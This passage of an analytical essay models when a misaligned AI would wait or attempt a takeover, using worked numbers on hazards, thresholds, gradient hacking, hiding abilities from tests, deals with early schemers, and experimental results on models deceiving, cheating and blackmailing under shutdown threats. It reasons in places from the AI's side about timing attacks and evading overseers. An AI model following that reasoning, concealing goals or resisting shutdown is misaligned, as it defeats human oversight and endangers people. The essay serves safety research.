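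In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes a switch away from good behavior that depends more on the state of society than on the strength of any one AI. Training may produce systems that seek influence, because performing well in training is a good way to get it. At first these systems gain influence by looking harmless while providing services, making money for their owners and giving reasonable policy advice. Meanwhile people hand over more and more work to automated systems, until society could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. The influence-seeking systems then have little reason to keep behaving well, since they care more about their influence after a collapse.

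Christiano's state variable is therefore society's ability to recover, which can drop overnight. He thinks the failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that would be the first time recovery was impossible. Suppose society has a safety margin of 10 points and loses one point a year as it automates. Crises come at random, once every four years on average, and each briefly removes 6 points. The margin would run out in year 10 without any crises, but a crisis any time after year 4 would exhaust it early, and the chance of one between years 4 and 10 is 78 per cent. On average, the systems switch shortly after year 7.

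The same crisis affects all the systems, so they can switch at the same time even if they aren't copies of one model. The first failures also make the crisis worse, which puts other systems in situations unlike any in their training, where they may fail too.

Some systems would probably misbehave sooner. In *What failure looks like*, an automated company might run off with the money, and an automated police force might seize resources to stop people from decommissioning it. But if people handle small failures well, they may never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to prompt a larger response. Control could also pass to the machines without any visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order, find that nothing happens, and only then realize that they had already lost control.

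### A simple model of waiting

Neither Bostrom nor Christiano says how long a misaligned AI would wait. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate what the length of the wait depends on.

Suppose an AI can make one attempt to take control. If it makes the attempt after t years, its chance of success is 1 − e^(−gt), where g measures how fast its position improves. With g at 0.5 a year, the chance is 39 per cent after one year, 63 per cent after two and 92 per cent after five. The hazard of waiting is λ, so the chance that the AI still has its opportunity after t years is e^(−λt). Success is worth 1, and failure is worth 0, the same as losing the opportunity. The AI should choose t to maximise

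e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−gt)).

Let q be its chance of success if it acts now. While it waits, q rises at the rate g(1 − q), but the AI also loses value at the rate λq, because it may lose the opportunity. It should act when the two are equal, which gives a threshold of

q = g/(g + λ).

With g at 0.5, three different hazards lead to very different behaviour:

| Hazard of waiting, per year | Best time to act | Chance of success at that time | AI loses its opportunity first | AI acts and fails | AI acts and succeeds |
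|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.8 years | 91% | 21% | 7% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 5 months | 20% | 59% | 33% | 8% |

The last three columns show what an observer would see if many such AIs existed. When the hazard is 0.05, one attempt fails for every ten that succeed. When it is 2, four fail for every one that succeeds, so people would probably see a failed attempt before a successful one. In all three cases the best policy is a threshold rule and the act is sudden, but only the AI with the lowest hazard acts late, meaning after most of the growth in its chances.

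In this model, the chance of success rises fastest at the start, which favours early action. An AI's capabilities might instead be of little use for a takeover until they were nearly sufficient for one. Suppose that the odds of success start at 1 to 22,000 and multiply by 7.4 every year, reaching even odds after five years. With a hazard of 0.5, the AI should then wait about five and a half years, until its chance of success is 75 per cent, even though there is a 94 per cent chance that it will have lost its opportunity by then. Waiting is worthwhile early on because the tiny chance of success grows about 7.4-fold a year, while the chance of surviving falls by only 39 per cent a year. If the hazard were above 2, the chance of surviving would fall faster than the chance of success could grow, so the AI should make its attempt on the first day, when the odds are still 1 to 22,000.

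### When failure is costly

A failed attempt may be worse for the AI than replacement. For example, its developers might have kept a copy of a well-behaved model and run it again later, but delete one that had attacked them. Let c be how much worse failure is than losing the opportunity, with success still worth 1. Going back to the first formula for the chance of success, the threshold becomes

q = [g + λc/(1 + c)]/(g + λ).

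If failure is as bad as success is good, c is 1, and the thresholds for the three hazards rise from 91 to 95 per cent, from 50 to 75 per cent and from 20 to 60 per cent. The largest change is for the AI with a hazard of 2, which should now wait 22 months instead of five. It has less than a 3 per cent chance of lasting that long, so nearly all such AIs would do nothing before their developers replaced them.

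A good peaceful outcome has the same effect as a costly failure. If an AI could expect half the value of a successful takeover by never attacking, and would lose that half if it attacked and failed, the thresholds would again be 95, 75 and 60 per cent.

### Why an AI might hurry

Developers largely determine the hazard, often without meaning to. Further training may change the AI's goal. If the AI performs well in training whatever its goal is, training puts no particular pressure on the goal to change or to stay the same, so it may drift as a side effect. People may not care whether one strange goal replaces another, but to the AI the change could be as bad as deletion. The developers may also apply a new safety method, or abandon the model because a competitor has released a better one or the company has a new chief executive.

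The AI might accept a small change to its goal. If a year of training gives it a goal worth 20 per cent less by the standards of its present one, this affects its timing as much as a hazard of about 0.22 a year would.

An AI might try to protect its goal by manipulating its own training, which researchers call *gradient hacking*. An AI that learned to do this before it was strong enough to take control could wait without training changing its goal. If taking control were easier than gradient hacking, the first serious attempt might come from a system that was still worse than people at many mental tasks. People would have a better chance of defeating it, and safety measures that a more capable AI would see through might still work.

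Replacement also matters less to an AI if its successor will have the same goal. Bostrom points out that such an AI might be indifferent to its own termination, and might even malfunction in a reassuring way so that the engineers who studied it would trust the next system more. Suppose the hazard is 2, but nine in ten replacements share the AI's goal and carry on from the same position. Only one replacement in ten is then a loss to the AI, so the effective hazard is 0.2. The threshold rises from 20 to 71 per cent, and the wait from five months to two and a half years. Developers could make shared goals less likely by changing the training data between one AI and the next. In the simple model, AIs would then make their attempts earlier, when they were weaker.

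An AI that knows it will be replaced in nine months loses nothing by waiting until the last day, when its chance of success is 31 per cent. If replacement instead comes at a random time, after nine months on average, the AI's best time to act is after about seven and a half months, if it is still in use. Its chance of both lasting that long and succeeding is only 12 per cent. Keeping the date secret therefore helps the developers, much as a random end to the work helps the hostile adviser's employer. An AI that waits until the last day of its nine months acts late in its own period of use, but this may still be very early in the growth of AI capability as a whole.

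A misaligned AI could also trade with people, seek legal rights or argue publicly for what it values. These options might serve it better than waiting or attacking if it is about as capable as a person and much weaker than everyone else combined. Its writings could go on persuading people after its developers had deleted it. In the simple model with a hazard of 2, an AI that plans to attack at the best time has, at the start, only an 8 per cent chance of success. If trade or persuasion would reliably bring it a tenth of what it wants, it should prefer them. The AI would have to admit that its values differ from people's, so its goal would show early and without an attack.

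All this assumes that the AI reasons well about its position. An overconfident AI may attack far too soon, and another may wait when acting would better serve its goals. An AI with a real chance of taking over would probably be good at reasoning in general, but its training may have given it little practice reasoning about its own future goals.

### Offers to early systems

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a scenario in which a misaligned AI called CoCo-Q works at an AI company in March 2028. It would like to seize power, but it finds no opportunity worth the risk of getting caught. It does most of its work properly and occasionally sabotages safety research. In December the company deploys a more capable model, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. CoCo-Q never tries to seize power, so nobody learns that it was misaligned.

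If CoCo-Q had nothing to lose by failing, it should attempt a takeover before its period of use ended, even with only a 1 per cent chance of success. But it would hold back if it valued its peaceful prospects at slightly more than 1 per cent of a successful takeover. An AI in such a weak position might therefore respond to quite a small offer.

Redwood Research proposes making such offers to AIs with no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future, directly or through successors. The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging its work, report security flaws and help make later AIs safe. In return, the company would give money to a foundation to spend on the AI's behalf, as long as the spending was harmless.

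Both sides could gain from a deal. Suppose that without one, the early AI has a 1 per cent chance of controlling the future, a later AI has 30 per cent and humans have 69 per cent. With the early AI's help, the later AI's chance falls to 10 per cent and the humans' chance rises to 90 per cent. In return, the humans promise the early AI 5 per cent of whatever they control. The early AI can then expect 4.5 per cent of the future instead of 1 per cent, and humans can expect 85.5 per cent instead of 69. Even an AI with a linear payoff should accept this. But if the early AI thinks there is only a one in ten chance that the humans will keep their promise, the offer is worth 0.45 per cent to it and it should refuse.

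Redwood Research suggests that companies promise compensation to an AI that reveals its misalignment. It considers credibility the main obstacle. An AI has no legal standing to enforce a contract, which is one reason for the foundation. A company that trains AIs to believe false things also gives them a reason to doubt its offers. Negotiating is risky for the AI too, because the company can learn its secrets while the AI, by default, forgets the conversation.

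The company may not be able to check whether the AI kept its side of the deal until much better tools exist, so Redwood Research expects most of the AI's payment to stay invested until then. An AI that trusts this arrangement has a reason to want humans to stay in control. An AI that cares mainly about the near future would get little from it, and would need earlier payment for help that the company can verify immediately.

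An AI that has read about such deals in its training data might also falsely confess to being misaligned, or might be unable to keep its promises in later conversations. Redwood Research therefore thinks payment should probably depend on whether the AI really was scheming and could help.

Like the payments that Forethought proposes, a genuine deal would reveal the AI's goal without an attack. But a company has to make the offer while the AI is weak. In the simple model with a hazard of 0.05, a misaligned AI expects a 72 per cent chance of success from the start, so the company would have to offer it a very large share of the future.

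### Now or never

In the simple model, the AI waits only because its chance of success is rising. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, considers an AI whose situation never changes. At each step it earns a reward of 1 and faces a fixed chance, p, that humans will shut it down for good. It can instead "confront" them, which carries a one-time penalty, C, and gives up that step's reward, but makes it safe for ever. Its discount factor is γ.

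Take Saklakov's example, in which γ is 0.99 and p is 1 per cent. If the AI never confronts anyone, each later reward counts for 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 times as much as the one before, once both discounting and the risk of shutdown are included. The total is 1/(1 − 0.9801), or about 50.25. If it confronts humans at once, it later gets rewards worth 0.99/0.01 = 99, minus the cost. The AI should therefore confront them if the cost is below

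99 − 50.25 = 48.75,

which is nearly 49 steps' worth of reward.

Saklakov's model has a threshold but no accumulation phase. As in Axelrod and Iliev's model when the stakes never vary, the AI should act on the first step or never. A less patient AI tolerates a much higher risk of shutdown without confronting humans. With γ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, it should confront them only if it would lose less than about 3.7 steps' worth of reward by doing so. Saklakov concludes that almost every misaligned AI will have an incentive to confront humans sooner or later, but his formula gives this AI a negative incentive when the loss is 5. A misaligned AI has the incentive only if it is patient enough and would lose little enough reward in the confrontation.

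The model also assumes that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q, and that failure ends all future reward. In the first example, the AI should then confront only if q × 99 is more than 50.25 plus the cost of confrontation. Even if that cost is zero, the chance of success must be above about 51 per cent.

Saklakov acknowledges that the choice is less simple if waiting raises the chance of success or lowers the cost. If the cost is again zero, the AI's chance of success starts at zero, and each step removes 1 per cent of the remaining chance of failure, the AI should wait until its chance of success reaches 67 per cent, which takes about 110 steps. By then there is a two in three chance that humans have already shut it down.

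Humans can also trigger a confrontation by trying to prevent one. Suppose confrontation is certain to succeed, as before, but loses the AI 60 units of value. At a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, the AI should cooperate. If worried humans raise the chance to 2 per cent, cooperation is worth only about 33.6, and the AI should confront them immediately. This switch would be sudden, but its timing would depend on what the humans did, not on growth in the AI's capability.

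*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a security dilemma, in which humans and AI might each have a reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. Saklakov goes further, arguing that no peace is stable if the AI would lose nothing by attacking, because humans who know this will try to shut it down first. That argument assumes each side knows the other's incentives. Humans who couldn't tell a hostile AI from a friendly one might keep trusting it for years, as the hostile adviser's employer did.

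### When the AI no longer needs people

An AI may also cooperate because it needs what people provide. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models humans and AI bargaining over how to divide a fixed stock of resources. In the model, an AI that doesn't care about people gives them a share only to keep them working and their institutions and infrastructure running, or because they could harm it if bargaining failed.

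How long a misaligned AI would wait depends mainly on its independence, θ, the fraction of its output that it could still produce without human help. If θ is 0.7, the AI gains 30 per cent of its full output from human cooperation, so it would give up at most 30 per cent of the resources to keep that cooperation. The AI's overall capability doesn't change this share, because making it ten times as productive multiplies its output by ten both with and without human help. Even a highly capable AI would keep giving up resources for human cooperation if it still needed human-run chip factories.

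Suppose AI has made resources five times as productive in human hands. People then need 20 per cent of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI is less than 80 per cent independent, some division leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other, but above 80 per cent no division does.

Whether people get 20 per cent depends on their bargaining power. Suppose that 5 per cent is enough to keep human workers and institutions functioning, and that people would be even worse off without an agreement. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would pay them 5 per cent, which by Mohseni's formula would leave them with about a third of the welfare they had before AI. It would pay the same share whether it was 50 or 90 per cent independent. Once it was 95 per cent independent, human help would be worth no more than it cost, and the payments would stop.

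This switch is late and sudden, but it wouldn't be the first sign that the AI didn't care about people. In the example Mohseni plots, the AI's bargaining power grows with its independence, so the human share shrinks well before the payments stop. People who measured what they received would see it fall towards the minimum, while a caring AI could go on giving them more. They would learn that the AI was indifferent to them, but not what it wanted instead.

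The payments might continue if people could still punish the AI, but that depends on how large the punishment is relative to the AI's output. Suppose people can destroy 40 units of output when the AI produces 100. That threat can secure them up to 40 per cent of the resources, even if the AI is completely independent. Once the AI produces 400 units, the same threat can secure only 10 per cent, which is half of what they need.

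Mohseni assumes, rather than derives from the model, that AI will become more independent as it grows more capable. But new kinds of work might keep people useful. Even if they didn't, an AI that had no use for people's resources might leave people alone. The model describes agreements at different stages of AI development, but not when an AI would choose to break one.

In a two-period extension, humans can halt AI development before the AI becomes independent, and they do so if they expect the next agreement to leave them worse off than halting would. An AI that could commit to fair future terms might prevent this, and it would have the strongest reason to offer them while humans could still stop it.

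An AI may have a reason to look weaker than it is. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and tests catch an AI hiding its abilities 30 per cent of the time. If continuing is worth 100 to the AI, it should hide them whenever the burden of hiding is less than 70. In Mohseni's model, this can hold for an aligned AI as well as a misaligned one, if it too values continuing. Humans would then not know how close the AI was to independence, and catching it hiding its abilities wouldn't show that it was misaligned.

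## What current AI systems show

A misaligned AI may be unable to wait even if waiting is its best policy. To act close to the best policy, as premise 4 requires, it would have to work out that waiting is best and then hide its goal from people who are looking for it.

### Clumsy lies and skilful ones

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thinks a misaligned AI would reveal itself early. In a 2016 passage quoted on LessWrong, he argues that a system with limited resources will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because lies soon get complicated. An AI that tried to fake them would do it badly at first, and people would notice. This scenario is called the "sordid stumble". In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel had already complained that people often treat arguments that a terrible outcome is possible as if they showed it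 was likely.

People are more likely to catch an AI's first lies if it has a motive to lie before it becomes good at lying. Suppose each generation of AIs tells ten lies, and overseers catch half of the first generation's lies, a quarter of the second's, and so on. The chance of catching at least one is 99.9 per cent for the first generation, 94 for the second, 74 for the third, 48 for the fourth and 27 for the fifth. People will almost certainly find out if the first generation has a motive to lie, but probably won't if the motive arrives only with the fifth. LessWrong's entry gives one reason to expect the skill to come before the motive. Many tasks reward an AI for being more capable in general, but few reward it for having exactly the goals a person has.

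Some AIs might also never go through a stage of lying badly. A system trained on customers' ratings learns from the start whatever earns high ratings, which may include flattery and leaving out bad news. It could become steadily better at misleading people without first telling an obvious lie that they could catch.

Developers who catch an AI lying will retrain it, but they can see only whether it stops misbehaving, not whether the bad goal is gone. Suppose each round of retraining has a 30 per cent chance of removing the goal, a 10 per cent chance of teaching the AI to hide it, and a 60 per cent chance of leaving the AI misbehaving openly, in which case the developers try again. Once the misbehaviour stops, there is a 25 per cent chance that the AI still has the goal, however many rounds it took.

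*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides some evidence that training can have this kind of side effect. When the model had an incentive to deceive, its deception rate was 51 per cent, and one form of honesty training reduced it to 40 per cent. Another form of honesty training, which used conversations graded for deception, raised the success rate of the model's lies from 41 to 76 per cent in one condition. Training in the opposite direction had almost the same effect on the success rate. Because these results come from two different methods, they don't show that a single treatment made lies both rarer and more successful, but they do show that developers can't assume honesty training leaves a model worse at lying.

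An AI's early mistakes would serve as a warning only if people took them seriously. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that people might ignore or play down early warnings, even if an AI manipulated people, acquired resources on its own or caused deaths.

### Steps and slopes

If a model followed a sharp threshold rule, its behaviour would stay the same as the stakes gradually rose, then switch abruptly at the threshold. If its choices were noisy, its rate of misbehaviour would instead follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and quickly near the threshold. Most experiments compare only two or three conditions, which is too few to draw the curve.

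*Lying to Win* (2026) used three levels of stakes in a game between a model and a person. With no threat, none of the models deceived. When the instructions defined what losing meant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash deceived in 1.3 per cent of games and Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B in 0.3 per cent. When the model faced shutdown, those rates rose to 27 and 42 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o still never deceived. The increase looks like a step, although losing a game and being shut down are different kinds of outcome. Tests that threatened a 1, 5 or 20 per cent chance of shutdown would show more about how deception changes as the threat grows.

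In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, the average rate of active deception rose from 50 per cent to 56 per cent when the researchers offered a reward and to 68 per cent when they applied pressure. Some models departed from this gradual pattern. GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2.5 per cent to 55 per cent under pressure, and GLM-5.2 deceived less with a reward than without one.

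It isn't clear which conditions produce the most deception. In the tool-use tasks of *DecepEval* (2026), incentives produced the most deception in eight of nine models, and pressure produced the least in all seven models not made by DeepSeek. Researchers may mean different things by "pressure". Higher stakes can also reduce deception. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that Llama-3.3-70B deceived more in higher-stakes cases in two sets of tests, but in a third it was more likely to tell an auditor about more serious rule violations. The researchers call these results very unclear.

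Peers can have a large effect on some models and none on others. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) put agents in teams with a peer that was silent, honest or deviant. DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78 per cent of the time with a silent peer, 45 per cent with an honest one and 98 per cent with a deviant one. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, but it never read its peer's messages, so its constant rate doesn't show how it would have responded to them.

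In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), repeated failure and criticism raised the cheating rate from 68 to 86 per cent among the three models that cheated. *Truthgate* (2026) set coding agents impossible tasks and found that a notice about monitoring cut cheating by Anthropic's Sonnet from 22 of 60 tasks to 8.

The noisy-choice formula converts each rate into a distance from the threshold, which puts these changes on one scale. For example, a rate of 2.5 per cent is 3.7 noise units below the threshold.

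| Change in conditions | Rate before | Rate after | Shift in noise units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-235B, from defined loss to shutdown threat | 0.3% | 42% | +5.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, from honest to deviant peer | 45% | 98% | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.5, from no inducement to pressure | 2.5% | 55% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, from defined loss to shutdown threat | 1.3% | 27% | +3.3 |
| Three models, with repeated failure and criticism | 68% | 86% | +1.1 |
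| Sonnet, with a monitoring notice | 37% | 13% | −1.3 |

None of these models goes from never misbehaving to always misbehaving, or the reverse. But a 42 per cent deception rate could arise in two ways. The model might deceive in 42 per cent of attempts at every game, which would be noise. Or it might deceive every time in 42 per cent of situations and never in the others, and so could have a sharp threshold in each situation.

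The counts in *Truthgate* help to separate these explanations. After the notice, Sonnet stopped cheating on 15 of the 22 tasks, continued on 7 and started on 1 new task. If all 60 tasks had been equally tempting and each attempt independent, we would expect it to continue on only about 3 and to start on about 5. It would continue on 7 or more by chance only about three times in a thousand. So the tasks differ in how strongly they tempt the model, and the notice seems to have been enough to stop the cheating on the less tempting ones. Measuring how sharp the change is on a single task would require running that task many times at each level of warning.

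### Twelve levels of pressure

*PropensityBench* (2025) comes much closer to varying one factor gradually. An agent has a task, a safe tool, and a dangerous tool that it is forbidden to use. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that the error isn't its fault. The researchers then send the agent up to twelve messages, each applying more pressure than the last, and record the level at which it first uses the forbidden tool. The six kinds of pressure include shortage of time, threats to the agent itself, and a decreasing chance that anyone will detect a risky action, which falls from over 90 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

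One of the benchmark's measures, "resilience", is the average level at which failing agents give in. An agent with no threshold can get a respectable score, so a high score doesn't establish that an agent has a high threshold. Suppose an agent ignores the pressure and has a 5 per cent chance of using the forbidden tool at each level, including the first, which has no pressure. It fails in 49 per cent of scenarios, at level 5.3 on average. An agent with a sharp threshold that varies from one scenario to the next could have the same failure rate and resilience score.

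Among runs that have held out so far, the share that give in at each level stays at 5 per cent for the indifferent agent and rises for an agent that responds to pressure. But pressure is only one possible explanation for a rise. By level ten the agent has also been failing for longer, and its messages come from more senior people. An agent that gave in more often as errors accumulated would show the same rise.

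### Consequences matter less than they should

The behavior of a planner that waits for a good opportunity should depend heavily on whether an act would work and whether anyone would see it. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with 23 models and over 600,000 samples. They built 11 situations in which a model could take "unsanctioned" action, meaning action people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picks out important messages for a chief executive could suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant.

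The researchers varied 12 features of each situation independently. Six were "strategic", such as a threat to replace the AI, a conflict between its goals and people's, human review of its actions, and whether the unsanctioned act would achieve its purpose. The other six included instructions about how to behave, the date and the amount of irrelevant text. To estimate the effects, the researchers fitted a formula of the same form as the noisy-choice formula, in which each feature moves the model some distance towards or away from acting. Because this formula assumes a smooth curve, the fit can't show whether the true response is a step.

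Giving the model a goal and creating a conflict over goals had some of the largest effects. When these changes had a clear effect, it was in the expected direction 92 per cent of the time. Human review and the chance that an act would achieve anything had small effects. Järviniemi and colleagues take these small effects as some evidence that the models aren't strongly driven by consequences. They add that their hints about whether an act would work were often subtler than their paragraphs about threats and conflicts, and that the models may not have noticed or believed the hints.

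Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of what the formula could explain, and for between 30 and 70 per cent in most models. That share showed no clear trend with capability, whereas one might expect it to rise if better models were becoming better schemers. The more capable models did respond more to a conflict over goals, and the effect was largest in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. But in the situation that contributed most to this result, the user had asked the model to send an urgent email, and the models often asked for clarification instead. The researchers think the explanation may be harmless, since a sharper disagreement gives a model more reason to check with the user.

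Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, also found that goals affect scheming more than pressure does. They tested five older models in 400 scenarios, each combining an ordinary short task with an opportunity to pursue something else covertly. With no long-term goal in the instructions and no pressure, a detector flagged scheming in 22 to 32 per cent of runs. Pressure alone added 2 to 8 percentage points. A stated long-term goal, such as ensuring the model's own continued use, raised the rate to between 74 and 81 per cent in four of the models, and adding pressure to the goal made little further difference.

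When the instructions said that people could see the agents' actions but not their reasoning, the rate rose by about 5 points in three of the models, whereas a patient planner's rate would fall. Ruan and colleagues suggest that mentioning monitoring may have made the conflict more prominent in the models' reasoning. If so, the models were responding to the kind of scenario described rather than to their chance of being caught.

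The absolute rates in *SchemeArena* deserve little trust. The researchers kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed during selection. When they compared the detector with human reviewers, its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that the reviewers also considered scheming) were both 83.03 per cent, and it missed no scheming. This is possible only if it flagged every run in which the reviewers found no scheming. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable because they all used the same detector, but a detector that reacts to any mention of a long-term goal would exaggerate the effect of giving a model one.

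### The end of the game

Language models don't seem to count back from the last round by default, as the hostile adviser did. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared models with people in a game where players contribute tokens over several rounds. When players could punish one another, people contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round than when they couldn't, while the models contributed between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens less. The models also punished generous players more than selfish ones, and a model punished in one round was hardly more likely to punish others in the next.

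Models can come close to the best policy in other tasks. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players repeatedly choose between options with different gains and losses and have to learn which are worth choosing. According to *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), the models it tested did better than people at this task and chose less randomly. That supports premise 4 for a well-defined task with quick feedback, but a takeover is not well defined, doesn't give quick feedback, and can't be practised repeatedly.

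The size of the payoffs may matter as well. In the noisy-choice formula, multiplying all payoffs by ten has the same effect as dividing the noise by ten, so agents should pick the higher-payoff option more often as the stakes rise. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) tested three payoff scales in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The models did worst at the smallest scale and about equally well at the other two. Some of this was due to confusion, as in Vietnamese, where Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have misread the small numbers and tried to maximize its penalties.

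Stopping problems would test the argument more directly. *LatentGym* (2026) includes a version of the *secretary problem*, in which a model sees 20 values one at a time and must accept one, with no return to earlier values. In the classic version, the player wins only by accepting the highest value and can compare each value only with earlier ones. The best policy is to reject the first seven values and then accept the first one higher than all of them, which wins 38 per cent of the time. In one *LatentGym* variant, the highest value is always above a certain level and the others are always below it. A model that discovers this level over its ten rounds should immediately accept any value above it. Its choices would show whether it had learned a threshold rule and how consistently it followed the rule, but not whether it had a hidden goal.

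An AI can also misbehave late without having waited for an opportunity. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) made questions steadily harder and found that a measure of deceptive behaviour rose with difficulty. Weaker models such as GPT-4.1 mini began to show this behaviour at a difficulty of 5, and stronger ones such as o4-mini at 20. The stronger models probably coped honestly for longer, rather than saving their deception for a better moment. In *LH-Deception* (2025), models that took more rounds to finish their tasks also deceived more. But some models may need more rounds because they are less capable, so this doesn't show that any model becomes more deceptive over time.

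### A lasting goal or the score at hand

The argument about AI applies only if the agent has a goal beyond its present task, because otherwise it has no reason to wait. Most of the misbehaviour in these experiments can be explained more simply as attempts to complete the task or raise the score.

In *Truthgate*, agents disclosed their cheating in all 46 of the cases that a person checked. An agent with a secret plan might cheat, but it would be unlikely to report this to its overseer. Models can also break promises without planning to deceive. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) had groups of models make public promises before choosing their actions in a game. The models often broke their promises for gain, but most of them did so without recognising it.

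A model that was hiding a goal should also behave better when it suspects a test. *CheatBench* (2026) found no less cheating in runs where agents said they suspected a test of their honesty. This was not a controlled experiment, so the most tempting situations may also have looked the most like tests. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with careful concealment. A reminder not to cheat often reduced cheating more than suspicion did, though not reliably. In a chess task, cheating fell sharply when the researchers changed one sentence so that the agent had to show its ability against other players instead of beating the best chess programs. If the agent had a lasting reason to cheat, such a small change would not have removed it.

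What models say about their motives can also mislead by suggesting that they are waiting for a chance to cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, DeepSeek and Qwen were the models that most often gave the risk of getting caught as their reason for refusing to cheat, but neither changed its behaviour when reminded that cheats could be caught.

The experiments with stated goals don't involve a lasting goal either. In *SchemeArena* the long-term goal came from the instructions, and the model had held it for a few minutes. The experiment shows what current models will do for a goal they are given, but not that they acquired one in training. Earlier work by Lynch and colleagues (2025), which Järviniemi and colleagues cite, is stronger evidence of harmful behaviour, since models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. It doesn't show that the models had a lasting goal,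 though, because a model may protect itself in such a scenario out of a settled wish to survive or because the scenario was written to elicit that behaviour.

### The systems that nobody catches

Some AI systems misbehave visibly, which shows that those systems aren't waiting to act on their goals. Others could still be waiting, because a system that waits successfully would not be among the observed failures.

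Suppose that of 1,000 AI models, 900 are aligned, 80 are misaligned and act at the first opportunity, and 20 are misaligned and wait. Tests catch 72 of the 80 that act early and none of the 20 that wait, so 928 models pass. The chance that a model is misaligned falls from 10 per cent before the tests to 3 per cent for one that passes. But the chance that it is misaligned and waiting rises slightly, from 2 per cent to 2.2 per cent, and 20 of the 28 misaligned models that remain are ones that wait.

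The overseer in this example has seen 72 failures. She would have seen the same number if there had been only 80 misaligned models, all of them impatient, so she can't infer from the number of failures whether the 20 patient models exist.

She can learn a little from how the failures happen. If the models she catches ignore monitoring, cheat when they suspect a test and confess afterwards, the training that produced them probably isn't producing many careful planners. This is decent evidence about similar models of similar ability, but it is weaker when developers change the training, and weakest for the models that behave best. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in none of its 180 runs in the experiment with peers. If those runs were independent, its true cheating rate in that situation is very likely below 1.7 per cent. The most natural explanation is that its training against cheating worked. But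 a model with a hidden goal and enough sense to wait would also not have cheated, since cheating on a small coding job would gain it almost nothing.

Experimenters also face a selection problem, which works in the opposite direction. The models typically did nothing wrong in the first versions of Järviniemi and colleagues' situations, so the researchers changed the situations until some did. They made these changes on randomly chosen models and combinations of features, so that no feature would look important merely because they had searched for it. But the rates of misbehaviour in such experiments are still much higher than they would be in ordinary use, so a reader who took them at face value would judge the impatient models too harshly. The rates also provide no information about the patient models.

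Longer experiments might expose some patient models. Ruan and colleagues propose giving agents time to accumulate resources or build trust, to see whether they put off misbehaving while they work towards a longer-term goal. An agent willing to settle for a small gain might then misbehave during the experiment. But one waiting for a real chance to take control would have no reason to ruin its good record over a simulated one, unless it couldn't tell the two apart.

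## What can be seen before the switch

A patient AI with a hidden goal and an AI without one would both keep a clean record in tests. An overseer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much she can learn from such a record. She starts with some odds that the AI is misaligned. After each action, she multiplies them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability that a misaligned AI would take that action divided by the probability that an aligned one would. If the two probabilities are equal for every action, the ratio is always 1, and even a very long record leaves the odds unchanged.

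The odds that an AI is misaligned do move if its behaviour differs even slightly from that of the intended AI. Suppose the intended AI asks for extra permissions in 10 per cent of its tasks and a misaligned one asks in 11 per cent. A single request is weak evidence, but the overseer can add up the evidence from many tasks by using the natural logarithm of the odds. If the AI is misaligned, each task adds 0.00054 *nats* to this logarithm on average, a quantity called the information per observation. Raising the chance that the AI is misaligned from 10 to 90 per cent takes 4.4 nats, or about 8,100 tasks. An AI that handles a million tasks a day would complete that many in about twelve minutes. If the misaligned AI asked in 20 per cent of its tasks, about 100 tasks would be enough.

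The overseer has no intended AI to compare with, so it is hard for her to know how often one would ask. If she can't say whether it would ask in 10 or 11 per cent of tasks, she can't learn anything from the extra requests. A misaligned AI that knew she was counting could also keep its requests to 10 per cent, probably without giving up much.

Researchers in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour, have worked out exactly which rewards an observer can't tell apart by watching behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that optimal behaviour can't reveal any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions optimal. An agent that slightly prefers an action therefore looks the same as one that strongly prefers it. Noisy agents reveal more about their rewards because they make serious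 mistakes less often than minor ones. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), only two kinds of change can't be detected from their behaviour. One is equivalent to giving the agent extra reward for entering a situation and taking it back when the agent leaves. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

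These theorems assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Before the switch, she has seen the agent act only in situations below the threshold, and many more goals fit that behavior than would fit its behavior in every situation.

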